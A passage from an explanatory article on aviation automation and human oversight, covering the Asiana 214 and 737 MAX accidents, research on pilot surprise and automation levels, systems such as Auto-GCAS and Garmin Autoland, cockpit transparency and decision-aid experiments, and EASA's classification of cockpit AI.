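At 500 feet, the approach may have looked acceptable at a glance because the speed was right and the aircraft was close to the intended path. But the aircraft was descending too fast with too little power, and Asiana's rules required a go-around. The NTSB reports that crews continue about 97 percent of such unstable approaches to a landing.

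The investigators judged that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have cleared the seawall. The crew therefore had about 24 seconds to begin one after the speed reached 137 knots. The pilot monitoring noticed the low speed after about 17 seconds, with seven left, but took another 11 to push the levers forward. If he had acted within a few seconds of noticing, the aircraft would probably have cleared the seawall.

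William Bramble and Cox, who led the human-performance side of the investigation, gave several reasons for the delay, Flight Safety Foundation reports. The speed surprised the crew, and each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around. The pilot flying had also lost a cue from the controls because he had not trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling on the column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds as the speed fell would have been harder to feel than the same increase from zero.

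Cox argues that the crew did not need to know why the autothrottle had stopped working, because they could have landed safely by setting normal approach power at 500 feet and finding out about HOLD afterwards. A pilot close to the ground should therefore correct the speed and path first and identify the mode later. This can be hard to do, because a pilot who believes the automation will add power in a moment has a reason to wait.

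The parties disagreed about how far the design was at fault. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline, in a submission to the NTSB, blamed the autothrottle logic and a low-speed alert that came too late for a recovery. According to Cox, Boeing had good reason to create HOLD, because pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle altogether to adjust the power briefly. The board named the crew's handling of the descent and the speed as the probable cause. It listed the system's complexity, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described poorly, as a contributing factor. According to Wings Magazine, the board's position was that the autothrottle did not fail, but its design could leave pilots unsure whether it was controlling the speed.

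The figures partly support the airline's argument. The speed fell below 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact, so a minimum-speed feature that also worked in HOLD would have begun adding power roughly nine seconds before the last chance for a go-around. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls airspeed and to develop requirements for low-energy alerts suited to the phase of flight. The existing alert was meant for cruise, where a pilot has far more height in which to respond.

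### Practised failures and unexpected ones

Startle and surprise often occur together, but they affect a pilot differently. Startle is a fast reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and the body's first reaction passes quickly. Surprise occurs when events don't match what the pilot expected, and it can last until the pilot finds an explanation. The Asiana crew had much to surprise them as the aircraft's speed fell, but no loud event to startle them.

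Annemarie Landman and colleagues set out this distinction in a 2017 model. In their account, people make sense of a situation through a frame, a set of expectations about how its parts fit together. When an event doesn't fit the frame, they have to find another, which takes effort and is harder under stress. A pilot whose frame includes a working autothrottle may interpret a low speed as a delay in its response before considering that the autothrottle has stopped controlling speed.

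In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots who handle emergencies well in training also do so when emergencies come without warning. Eighteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced stalls, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and engine failures on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and in similar ways when the events were presented as they are in training, but their responses varied widely and were often less appropriate when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly.

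Landman's group found a similar difference when 20 airline pilots recovered a simulated aircraft from a stall. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. Both samples were small, but the participants were airline pilots and the researchers compared each pilot's performance with and without the surprise, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

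Less predictable training may help. In a later experiment, again with 20 pilots, Landman and colleagues gave one group varied failures without telling them what to expect, while the other group practised in a predictable way. The first group did better in a surprise test afterwards. The benefit may fade over the months between an airline pilot's simulator sessions, and a simulator can never surprise pilots completely, because they know something will probably go wrong.

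### The response Boeing assumed

Aircraft designs also rely on assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing everyone on board: Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 (189 people) and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 (157 people). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared what the pilots did with what Boeing had assumed they would do.

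The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle sensor was enough to trigger it. A pilot could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

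Boeing assessed the danger of a false activation by having pilots respond to one in an engineering simulator. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, promptly trim away the extra force, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. On that basis, it rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how reliable the supporting systems had to be.

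Boeing's simulator test reproduced the stabilizer movement without the failure that might cause it, so the test pilots had only that movement to explain. In both accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's. The pilots faced all of these indications before the same false reading set off MCAS.

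| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, preceding flight of the same aircraft | Countered several movements, then cut power to the stabilizer motor | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered movements more than 20 times in six minutes, the last few incompletely | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered two movements, cut power to the motor, then apparently restored it | Crashed |

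The way the stabilizer moved may have made the fault harder to identify. The word "runaway" suggests continuous movement, and Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise such movement as a runaway. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so for five seconds the pilot seemed to have solved the problem.

Incomplete corrections also add up. If each activation moves the stabilizer by an amount m, and the pilot reverses a fraction f of it, then after n activations the remaining error is:

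`error = n × m × (1 − f)`

If a pilot reverses 80 percent of each MCAS activation, the nose-down trim left after five activations equals that of one uncorrected activation. The pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up while other alarms distract them.

The crew of the preceding Lion Air flight worked out the right response, but only after MCAS had activated several times. The captain cut power to the trim motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The Ethiopian crew found the correct switches much sooner, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving them only a hand-turned wheel to trim with. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim commands about half a minute before impact, consistent with power being back on, and MCAS moving the stabilizer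 again five seconds later.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told 737 MAX operators to revise the runaway stabilizer procedure to warn that the nose-down movements might repeat and to say that the trim cutout switches should stay off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months after that directive. Better instructions can help a crew identify the fault, but they do not reduce the force on the controls while the crew corrects it.

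The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA have manufacturers of all US-certified airliners assess these effects, that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and that aircraft give crews better tools for identifying the most urgent action. The board relied on preliminary accident reports from other countries' investigators, and it evaluated the certification process, not the crews. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed, but they are enough to show that a safety case should not depend on an immediate, correct response that nobody tested under realistic conditions.

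Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A light could have shown pilots that MCAS was moving the stabilizer, but it would have helped only those who knew what MCAS was. Boeing had not described the system in the manual that crews used before the first accident.

### Does more automation make taking over harder?

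Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes a failed recovery more likely, which accidents alone cannot show. They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage. They then compared routine performance, performance when the automation failed, workload and situation awareness across these designs.

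With more automation, people performed better when it worked but worse when it failed. They also tended to have less workload and poorer situation awareness. These losses were most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, which fits Parasuraman's point that people usually interpret the evidence for an action before selecting it.

If the result holds on the flight deck, designers face a trade-off between smooth routine operation and recovery from rare failures. The right balance depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a more automated design prevents two errors in every 1,000 flights but raises the chance of a failed recovery from 10 to 40 percent. If an error and a failed recovery do equal harm, the design is better as long as the automation fails on fewer than about seven flights in 1,000, since 0.3 × 7 is roughly 2. If a failed recovery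 is a hundred times worse, the limit is about seven flights in 100,000.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, who had questioned how useful levels of automation are to designers, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from many interacting parts, so they would rather build design principles from studies of real work than deduce performance from a scale of automation levels. In 2020, they reported that an experiment with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator did not show the predicted trade-off. Such experiments can recruit few participants, so they can miss a moderate effect.

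In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model, arguing that simplified and extended versions can answer some of Kaber's concerns. For airline cockpits, the meta-analysis gives a reason to test recovery whenever a design begins choosing actions for the crew, but its averages are a poor guide to how large the loss would be for a trained crew on a particular aircraft. The meta-analysis also concerns automation that fails, whereas on Asiana 214 the autothrottle worked as designed and the harm came from the crew's belief that it was doing more than it was.

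### Two systems meant to act unasked

If a pilot may be unable to take over in time, the machine can act instead. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It waits until the pilot could hardly recover without it, then pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

Simple geometry shows how late it can wait. If the aircraft flies at speed V in a dive of angle γ, and the pull-up gives it an upward acceleration a, the height it loses while levelling off is about:

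`height lost = V²(1 − cos γ)/a`

At 450 knots in a 30-degree dive, an aircraft pulling out with a net upward acceleration of about four times gravity loses roughly 600 feet. Because it is descending at 380 feet per second, a system that gave the pilot two seconds to approve the manoeuvre would have to request approval about 760 feet higher, where a fighter pilot may well be diving on purpose and about to pull out. A system that acts without approval can wait, which avoids most of these unwanted interventions, but if the map or the predicted path is wrong, there is almost no room left for any other safeguard to work.

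The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s the service and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In one case, in 2016, a student in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor called to him over the radio. The count comes from the system's owner and maker, but the evidence for a save is strong when the pilot was unconscious, because nobody else on board could have pulled up. The count also leaves out unwanted activations, and a fighter's record is weak evidence about airliners, which fly less steeply and cannot pull up as hard.

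Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, acts much earlier and keeps control for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio and lands. It can engage when someone presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may no longer be able to fly. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) describes the system's first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and landed near Denver under Autoland's control, although neither pilot was incapacitated.

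The official and company statements agree on the landing but leave some doubt about how Autoland engaged:

- Garmin confirmed an emergency activation and a successful landing, in a statement that AIN (2025) printed, but did not say what had started it.
- The FAA said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025).
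- The operator's chief executive said that it activated on its own after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels, as FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports. (Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the cabin.)

The claim that Autoland engaged by itself therefore rests on the operator's account, which neither of the other statements contradicts. In AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator says the crew decided to let the system keep control, out of "conservative judgment". Some headlines, including that one, called the activation itself a crew decision. Management by exception worked as intended here, since the crew had time to object and chose not to.

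Their choice is easy to defend. AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over* reports that the aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. At that height, a person without extra oxygen can think clearly for only minutes. Lack of oxygen also impairs judgement without the person noticing, so pilots who feel well may be poor judges of whether they should take over. These two had put on masks, which lowers that risk, but they could not be sure what else had failed.

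The event also showed a drawback of acting early. Autoland's radio messages report that the pilot is incapacitated, which was wrong in this case. Controllers who believe nobody can answer may clear the area and stop asking for information that a conscious crew could give. A system that waited for stronger evidence of incapacity would raise fewer false alarms, but might leave an unconscious pilot without help for longer.

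### Authority and responsibility

US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the automation's actions, which is reasonable if the pilot can see what the automation is doing and stop it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could move the stabilizer repeatedly based on readings from a single sensor, yet the pilots responsible for the outcome were at first given no description of the system. Under the FAA's 2003 human-factors design standard, automation should allow manual override and should not interfere with manual work, but the standard is guidance for designers and does not guarantee pilots either protection.

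Manufacturers differ on whether pilots can override the flight computers' limits. On an Airbus with all its protections working, the computers limit the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a frightened pilot can pull the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. On the Boeing 777, the pilot feels growing resistance near such a limit but can pull through it, which allows for emergencies that the engineers did not foresee.

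The argument for letting pilots override automation is strongest when it may be acting on false information. MCAS responded correctly to the reading it received, and only a person comparing that reading with the other cockpit instruments could tell the reading was wrong. Airliners in passenger service seldom reach the steep angles for which Boeing designed MCAS, so when it acted, a faulty sensor was always a likely explanation. The argument against override is that pilots may cancel an action that would have saved them, particularly when startled, disoriented or short of oxygen.

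A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let w be the chance that the machine is wrong when it acts, r the chance that the pilot reverses a wrong action in time, and s the chance that the pilot cancels a right one. If both mistakes do the same harm, an override prevents more harm than it causes when:

`w × r > (1 − w) × s`

Suppose pilots reverse 80 percent of wrong actions and cancel 5 percent of right ones, and that cancelling a right action does as much harm as reversing a wrong one does good. If one action in ten is wrong, then in every 1,000 actions pilots reverse 80 wrong ones and cancel 45 right ones, so the override is worth having. If only one in 100 is wrong, they reverse 8 wrong ones and cancel about 50 right ones, so it does more harm than good. Pilots have an override for the F-16 system because it does little harm there, since an unconscious pilot can't cancel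 a right action. Both rates are largely unknown for airline crews, and the experiments on surprise suggest that crews would reverse a smaller share of wrong actions in an emergency than in a rehearsed test.

An override can also be available but of little use. The Ethiopian pilots could stop MCAS, but only with switches that also disabled their own electric trim. The Asiana pilot could overrule the autothrottle by moving the levers, so easily that he did not realise he had also lost its low-speed protection.

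## Displays and dialogue that keep the pilot informed

The display showed the Asiana crew the word HOLD for more than a minute, but it did not indicate that the autothrottle would let the speed fall. Designers have tried to supply such information with aids that describe what the automation is doing, announce its next action, request the pilot's approval for it, or show how a failure affects the rest of the flight. A few systems also track the pilot's eyes. Pilots generally like these aids, but few experiments have measured whether pilots make fewer mistakes with them.

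### What, why and what next

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The last column applies Chen's levels to the Asiana approach.

| Level | What the interface shows | Asiana's autothrottle |
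|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goal, status and action | Autothrottle in HOLD |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints behind the action | A pilot moved the thrust levers to idle |
| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | Speed will keep falling, no low-speed protection |

The flight mode annunciator gave the crew only the first level. The third level would probably have helped them most, because they needed to add power more than they needed to know why the speed was falling. It is also the hardest to provide, since a useful prediction may depend on what the pilot means to do next.

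Longer explanations take more time to read and add clutter to the display. A 20-word message takes about four to seven seconds to read, and the Asiana crew had only seven seconds left when the instructor noticed the low speed. A message for that moment would have to give the consequence in two or three words and leave the reasons for later.

Laboratory results on workload are more encouraging. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people command simulated unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent that proposed two plans for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked information. As the agent showed more of its reasoning and predictions, people chose better plans, with no increase in response time or workload. A review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) also found that transparency tended to improve awareness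 and performance without clearly increasing workload.

But more information can make people less careful. Julia Wright and colleagues, also at the Army laboratory, studied people who supervised a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer bad suggestions when they could see the agent's reasons, but became more complacent again when the researchers added ambiguous details.

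These participants were not airline crews, and their task was to judge one proposal after another. A pilot who glances at an annunciator during a radio call has less time to read an explanation and may not know that one is needed. People also have good reason to read what an agent shows them when it is wrong in three missions out of eight. Pilots would have less reason to read an autopilot's explanations, which would nearly always show that it was working correctly.

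### Announcing the next action

A simpler remedy is to tell the pilot what the automation is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, 2018). They reasoned that a message about the system's next action could restore some of the sense of agency that automation weakens. The messages increased people's acceptance of the system and improved their performance, and the researchers conclude that the approach can help supervisors keep a strong sense of control.

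This goes further than the earlier agency experiments, which did not measure performance. But a pilot's sense of control may not reliably show whether the pilot is checking. If Wegner is right that thinking of an event beforehand adds to that sense, an announcement could strengthen it without any checking. A pilot who reads "descending to 4,000 feet" might feel more in control of the descent even if the correct altitude is 5,000. To find out whether announcements help pilots catch such errors, an experimenter would have to announce some wrong actions.

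In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tried announcing automated actions on a simulated flight deck. Their prototype worked through an engine-shutdown checklist after the oil overheated in cruise, with the other pilot incapacitated. It showed finished steps in green, the current step in white and waiting steps in amber. Before each action, it displayed a countdown of five to ten seconds so that the pilot could stop the action. In some runs, a voice also described the actions, or the throttle lever moved by itself.

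Four pilots tried it: two military pilots, one commercial and test pilot, and one private pilot. The researchers interviewed them but did not measure their performance. All four had trouble with the timing. One said that the checklist moved on whether or not he was keeping up, while another warned that long delays lead a pilot to watch the timer and neglect almost everything else. To check every step before it happens, a pilot has to look at least once per countdown, or 6 to 12 times a minute. Longer countdowns require less frequent looks but make the pilot keep watching for longer, so both complaints can be valid.

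The pilots had supplied the timings at an earlier workshop. Their estimates probably described how long a crew takes to do each step when the person doing it already knows what comes next. Someone supervising the same step has to find it on the display, work out what it will do and decide whether to object, while also flying the aircraft. One pilot pointed out that he needed to start a descent before the checklist was finished, because the aircraft could not hold its altitude on one engine. The prototype had also failed to set the remaining engine to maximum continuous thrust before shutting down the other.

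Even the countdown was ambiguous. One pilot realised that a step was his to do only after the countdown reached zero and nothing happened. The assistant left critical actions, such as the engine master switch, to the pilot, who had to take over a half-finished procedure. If the pilot intervened earlier, the whole system switched off, so he could not reject one step without losing help with all the others.

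The pilots also objected to constant narration, which could drown out a controller's instructions. They preferred a chime or a short spoken summary of important actions, which fits Latorella's results on voice messages. Saunders and colleagues suggest the assistant instead recommend actions for the pilot to start, or share the movement of critical switches with the pilot. Either change would bring the design closer to management by consent.

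### Approving a plan without finding its flaw

Even when automation needs a pilot's consent to act, the pilot may approve something wrong. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied both what pilots prefer and how well they use their right to refuse. In a survey published in 2000, airline pilots generally preferred automation that asks for their consent, although heavy workload, time pressure and other factors affected their preference.

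In a simulator study published in 2001, Olson and Sarter asked pilots to accept or reject proposed changes to the flight, some of which contained conflicts. They varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display design. The pilots often approved proposals without noticing the conflict. The preference for consent in the survey is therefore not evidence that consent protects a flight.

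A controller might ask a crew to cross a point at 10,000 feet, and the flight management computer might propose a descent that meets this restriction but breaks a speed limit further on. A pilot who checks the proposal only against the instruction will see that the altitude matches and may accept it. To find the conflict, the pilot has to check what else the plan will change. The pilot can do this before approving the plan, but the display may not show the necessary information.

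Asking for the pilot's consent prevents only the errors the pilot notices. If one proposal in 100 has a serious flaw and the pilot finds 40 percent of the flaws, then in 1,000 proposals the pilot prevents about four errors and approves about six. To prevent more, designers can make flaws easier to see or reduce the number of flawed proposals, but adding a second "confirm" button would do neither.

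Under management by exception, a pilot who fails to notice a proposal in time has in effect approved it. Under management by consent, the automation can't act until the pilot approves, so consent is safer for a route change that can wait a minute.

### NASA's diversion planner

NASA's researchers tried to make approval better informed by letting the pilot question the automation's proposal. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues describe three tenets that they derived from crew resource management:

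- **Transparency:** the operator can see what the automation recommends and why.
- **Two-way communication:** the operator and the automation can exchange information about goals, confidence and reasons.
- **Operator-directed execution:** the operator decides which tasks to delegate and carries out the final action.

These tenets were applied to a planner that ranks airports for an aircraft that can't continue to its destination. The planner combines weather, terrain, fuel, distance, runways and the aircraft's condition into a score. In an early trial, five dispatchers and five airline pilots found it useful but did not always understand the ranking. One participant was unsure whether it put weather, distance or time first, and so relied more on personal judgement.

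The next version showed the factors behind each score and how heavily the planner weighted them. The operator first chose a "play", a prepared response to an event such as a medical emergency. The play set the weights and opened a checklist that showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver for a sick passenger. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about arrival time could move a slider and see whether the ranking changed.

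Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, compared this version with a plainer one at a simulated ground station. The plainer version also ranked the airports and gave some reasons, but it lacked the table of factors, the adjustable weights and the electronic checklist. Four dispatchers and two airline pilots each followed up to 30 aircraft for 50 minutes with each version and arranged about six diversions per session. They then rated their agreement or confidence from 1 to 9.

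| Average rating | Plainer version | Teaming version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.17 | 5.67 | .41 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard, rushed task | 7.33 | 8.00 | .24 |
| Found its recommendations acceptable | 5.33 | 6.67 | .12 |
| Confident that its recommendations were appropriate | 5.33 | 6.67 | .17 |
| Confident in the diversions they chose | 6.33 | 7.83 | .01 |

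All six participants preferred the teaming version, with average scores above 8 on a scale where 9 meant full preference for it. But only their confidence in their own choices differed significantly between versions, and people can be confident in poor choices. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit on the other measures because it had only six participants. The one significant result could also be due to chance, since there were five comparisons.

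Brandt and colleagues call this an initial study to demonstrate the features and gather feedback. Battiste and colleagues add that workload ratings and participants' gaze durations both indicated lower workload with the teaming version, but they give no figures. The voice functions worked less well. Speech recognition was unreliable, and the synthetic voice sometimes talked over the operator and the pilot.

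The researchers then put the tools on a tablet in a flight simulator. Twelve airline transport pilots each dealt with six 15-minute problems, three with the teaming features and three without. The pilots significantly preferred the teaming features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions.

The paper's abstract is more favourable. According to it, pilots reported that the tools made diversion decisions easier and reduced their workload. It also claims that the features increase trust when trust is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. To support that claim, the researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice and show that trust changed with it, and the ratings they report do not do this. The tablet study is good evidence that airline pilots would welcome such a tool, but it does not show whether they would choose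 better airports with it.

### The Delft route-planning displays

At Delft, Reitsma came closer to measuring the quality of the decision. His displays showed how a failure or a weather warning affected the available options, but did not recommend an airport or a route, because he wanted pilots to form their own plans. If the aircraft lost its anti-ice system, for example, the map coloured the area where icing had been reported. Other displays showed the vertical path, the effects of speed and time, the functions that still worked, and a list of tasks and alerts.

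Thirty-two Dutch airline pilots took part, all current or former holders of a Boeing 737 qualification, with an average of about 9,300 flight hours. Each handled four failures in cruise, two with a modernised 737 cockpit and two with the new displays, and had unlimited time to decide what to do. The pilots thought aloud and answered questions after each run. Reitsma counted a decision as informed if the pilot showed awareness of every factor that mattered, regardless of which airport they chose.

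| Failure | Informed, standard displays | Informed, new displays | Located the hazardous weather, standard | Located the hazardous weather, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo fire | 7 of 14 | 11 of 15 | None in this scenario | None in this scenario |
| Hot-air leak | 2 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Hydraulics and anti-skid | 1 of 14 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| Generator drive | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

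In total, pilots made informed decisions in 29 of 60 runs with the new displays (48 percent) and 12 of 57 without them (21 percent). The dissertation describes this as almost three times as many, but the rate was about 2.3 times as high. It gives no significance test. If the displays had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. Each pilot flew several runs, so they were not fully independent, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

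Much of the gain came from showing weather warnings on a map. Pilots normally receive these warnings as coded text, which might report severe icing north of 46 degrees latitude within a named region of airspace. Many pilots with the standard displays overlooked the region's boundary and thought the warning covered everything north of the line. The new displays marked the affected area on the map. Pilots using them also pointed at the map while working out a route, which Reitsma takes as a sign that they were more involved in planning.

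The new displays also helped with some system failures. After the generator failure, eight of 15 pilots with the standard displays planned to use an automatic brake setting that would not have worked, compared with two of 15 with the new ones. But when a hydraulic leak and an anti-skid failure both lengthened the landing, only four of 16 pilots with the new displays recognised them as separate causes, about the same proportion as in the other group.

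Seven of these pilots accepted the display's calculated landing distance without checking it, so they had the right number without understanding it. The new displays did not significantly shorten this scenario across all pilots, but they saved about five minutes when Reitsma left out those who had calculated the distance themselves. The saving therefore came partly from pilots skipping a check, and if the calculation had been wrong, they would have had little chance of finding out before landing.

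Colour had a similar effect on the choice of airport. In the cargo-fire scenario, the fire service at the nearest airport was meant for aircraft up to 12 metres long, and the 737 is about 40 metres long. The display marked that airport in amber and gave the reason in a menu. Of the 15 pilots who used the display, four did not understand the limitation. Two never opened the menu, one misread it, and one avoided the airport because of the colour alone. Of the 11 who understood, only five learned of the limitation from the display, while six knew of it from the briefing or the documents.

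The pilot who avoided the amber airport made the right choice without knowing why. He would have avoided it even if the database had been out of date, or if the fire had been so bad that landing quickly mattered more than having a large fire crew on the ground. Two pilots with the standard displays knowingly put a quick landing ahead of a large fire crew. Reitsma also describes a student with no flying experience who tried the displays and decided almost instantly from the orange symbols. When colour makes a decision this easy, it can also remove the reason to look further.

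Experienced pilots did not decide faster with the new displays. After the generator failure, they took about three minutes longer to decide and rated their workload significantly higher. They had also completed more checklists, 12.4 on average compared with 7, which may explain the higher workload. Workload did not differ significantly in the other three scenarios. Reitsma had expected the displays to save time and effort, and he suggests that pilots took longer because they could see more factors to weigh. If so, the extra time is worthwhile in cruise with plenty of fuel, but the experiment did not test pilots who were short of time.

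The study's design slightly favoured the new displays. All the pilots flew in an invented region with unfamiliar airports, using the standard displays in the first and third runs and the new ones in the second and fourth, so they knew the region a little better each time they switched to the new displays. The scoring also depended on what pilots said aloud, and a hazard drawn on a map is easier to mention than one remembered from a text message. Neither point is likely to explain why all 31 pilots with the new displays located the turbulence, while only eight of 29 with the standard ones did.

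### Systems that watch the pilot

All these displays work only if the pilot looks at them. An eye tracker could detect when the pilot has not looked and trigger a cue. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that such cues improved the performance of military mission commanders in a realistic simulation of a drone command centre. It also describes earlier work that used eye tracking to predict when someone was about to forget the last step of a task after achieving its main goal. A pilot who restores a system but forgets to reset the associated switch would make a similar mistake.

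A wrong cue of this kind does little harm. Air-Guardian, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further by taking control when needed. Yin, Chahine and colleagues describe it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2023). A neural network steers from camera images, and a second calculation maps which parts of the image most influenced its steering. The system compares this map with a map of the pilot's attention, which it gets from an eye tracker or from another network trained to imitate pilots. The pilot controls the aircraft while the two maps agree, and the system intervenes when they diverge.

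The researchers demonstrated the method with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. They report that it was especially effective when too much information had distracted the pilot. This is evidence that the method can improve navigation in those scenarios, but they differ greatly from the work of airline crews, which is largely reading instruments and planning.

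A difference in attention between the pilot and the network also does not show which is wrong. The pilot may be looking at a nearby aircraft that the network has missed, or may have looked at the important object a moment earlier. Suppose a pilot is dangerously inattentive 1 percent of the time, and a monitor detects 90 percent of these moments but also reacts in 10 percent of normal ones. By the formula given earlier for alerts, only about 8 percent of its reactions would be justified. That might be tolerable if each reaction were a gentle cue at the edge of a display. If each reaction moved the controls, most would leave an attentive pilot to understand and reverse an action they had not requested.

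### How Europe's regulator classifies cockpit AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the human keeps. It set out the scheme in its guidance for machine-learning applications and published the second issue of that guidance in March 2024.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
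| 1B | Helps the human make decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the human directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under human supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the human intervening when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA defines three levels of AI: assistance (level 1), human-AI teaming (level 2) and advanced automation (level 3). It divides teaming into cooperation (2A), in which the AI helps a person reach their own goal, and collaboration (2B), in which the person and the AI work toward a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as it changes.

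The scheme covers only AI, so it excludes most of the automation on today's airliners. If the experimental systems above used AI, the Delft displays would fit level 1A and NASA's planner level 1B. The assistant with the countdown would be close to 2B while a pilot supervised it, and would move toward level 3 if it ran the checklist while the pilot was out of the seat. The same device can therefore need different levels of oversight depending on the situation, as the pilots in that study also recognised.

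In its guidance, EASA asks for explanations that suit the user and are understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. Developers therefore have to decide what a pilot needs to know during an approach, which may be far less than an engineer needs when investigating a fault. EASA also asks developers to monitor whether the system is operating within the conditions it was designed for, and to tell the user when relying on it is unsafe. This addresses Pritchett's complaint that most autonomous systems cannot signal that they are reaching their limits.

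In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. The notice opened a consultation, and its text has no regulatory force until EASA adopts a final version.

A broader specification, CS 25.1302, already applies to airliner cockpits, with or without AI. It requires equipment behaviour that matters to the crew's work to be predictable and unambiguous, and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. An automated checklist would have difficulty meeting either requirement if a pilot could mistake its countdown for a step of his own, or if it shut down completely when he rejected a single action.

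## What the second pilot adds to monitoring

If one pilot overlooks a wrong mode, the other may notice it. Airlines depend on this second check, but many of the experiments on displays and checklists tested one pilot at a time.

### How two pilots share the watching

Suppose a controller clears an A320 to climb to a new altitude with the autopilot on. The pilot flying sets the altitude on the panel and says it aloud. The pilot monitoring cross-checks the setting by reading it from the main flight display and confirming that it matches the clearance. With a thousand feet left to climb, the pilot monitoring makes the callout "one thousand to go", which directs both pilots' attention to the coming capture. If the aircraft then climbs through the altitude, the pilot monitoring has to say so and insist on a correction, which pilots call a challenge.

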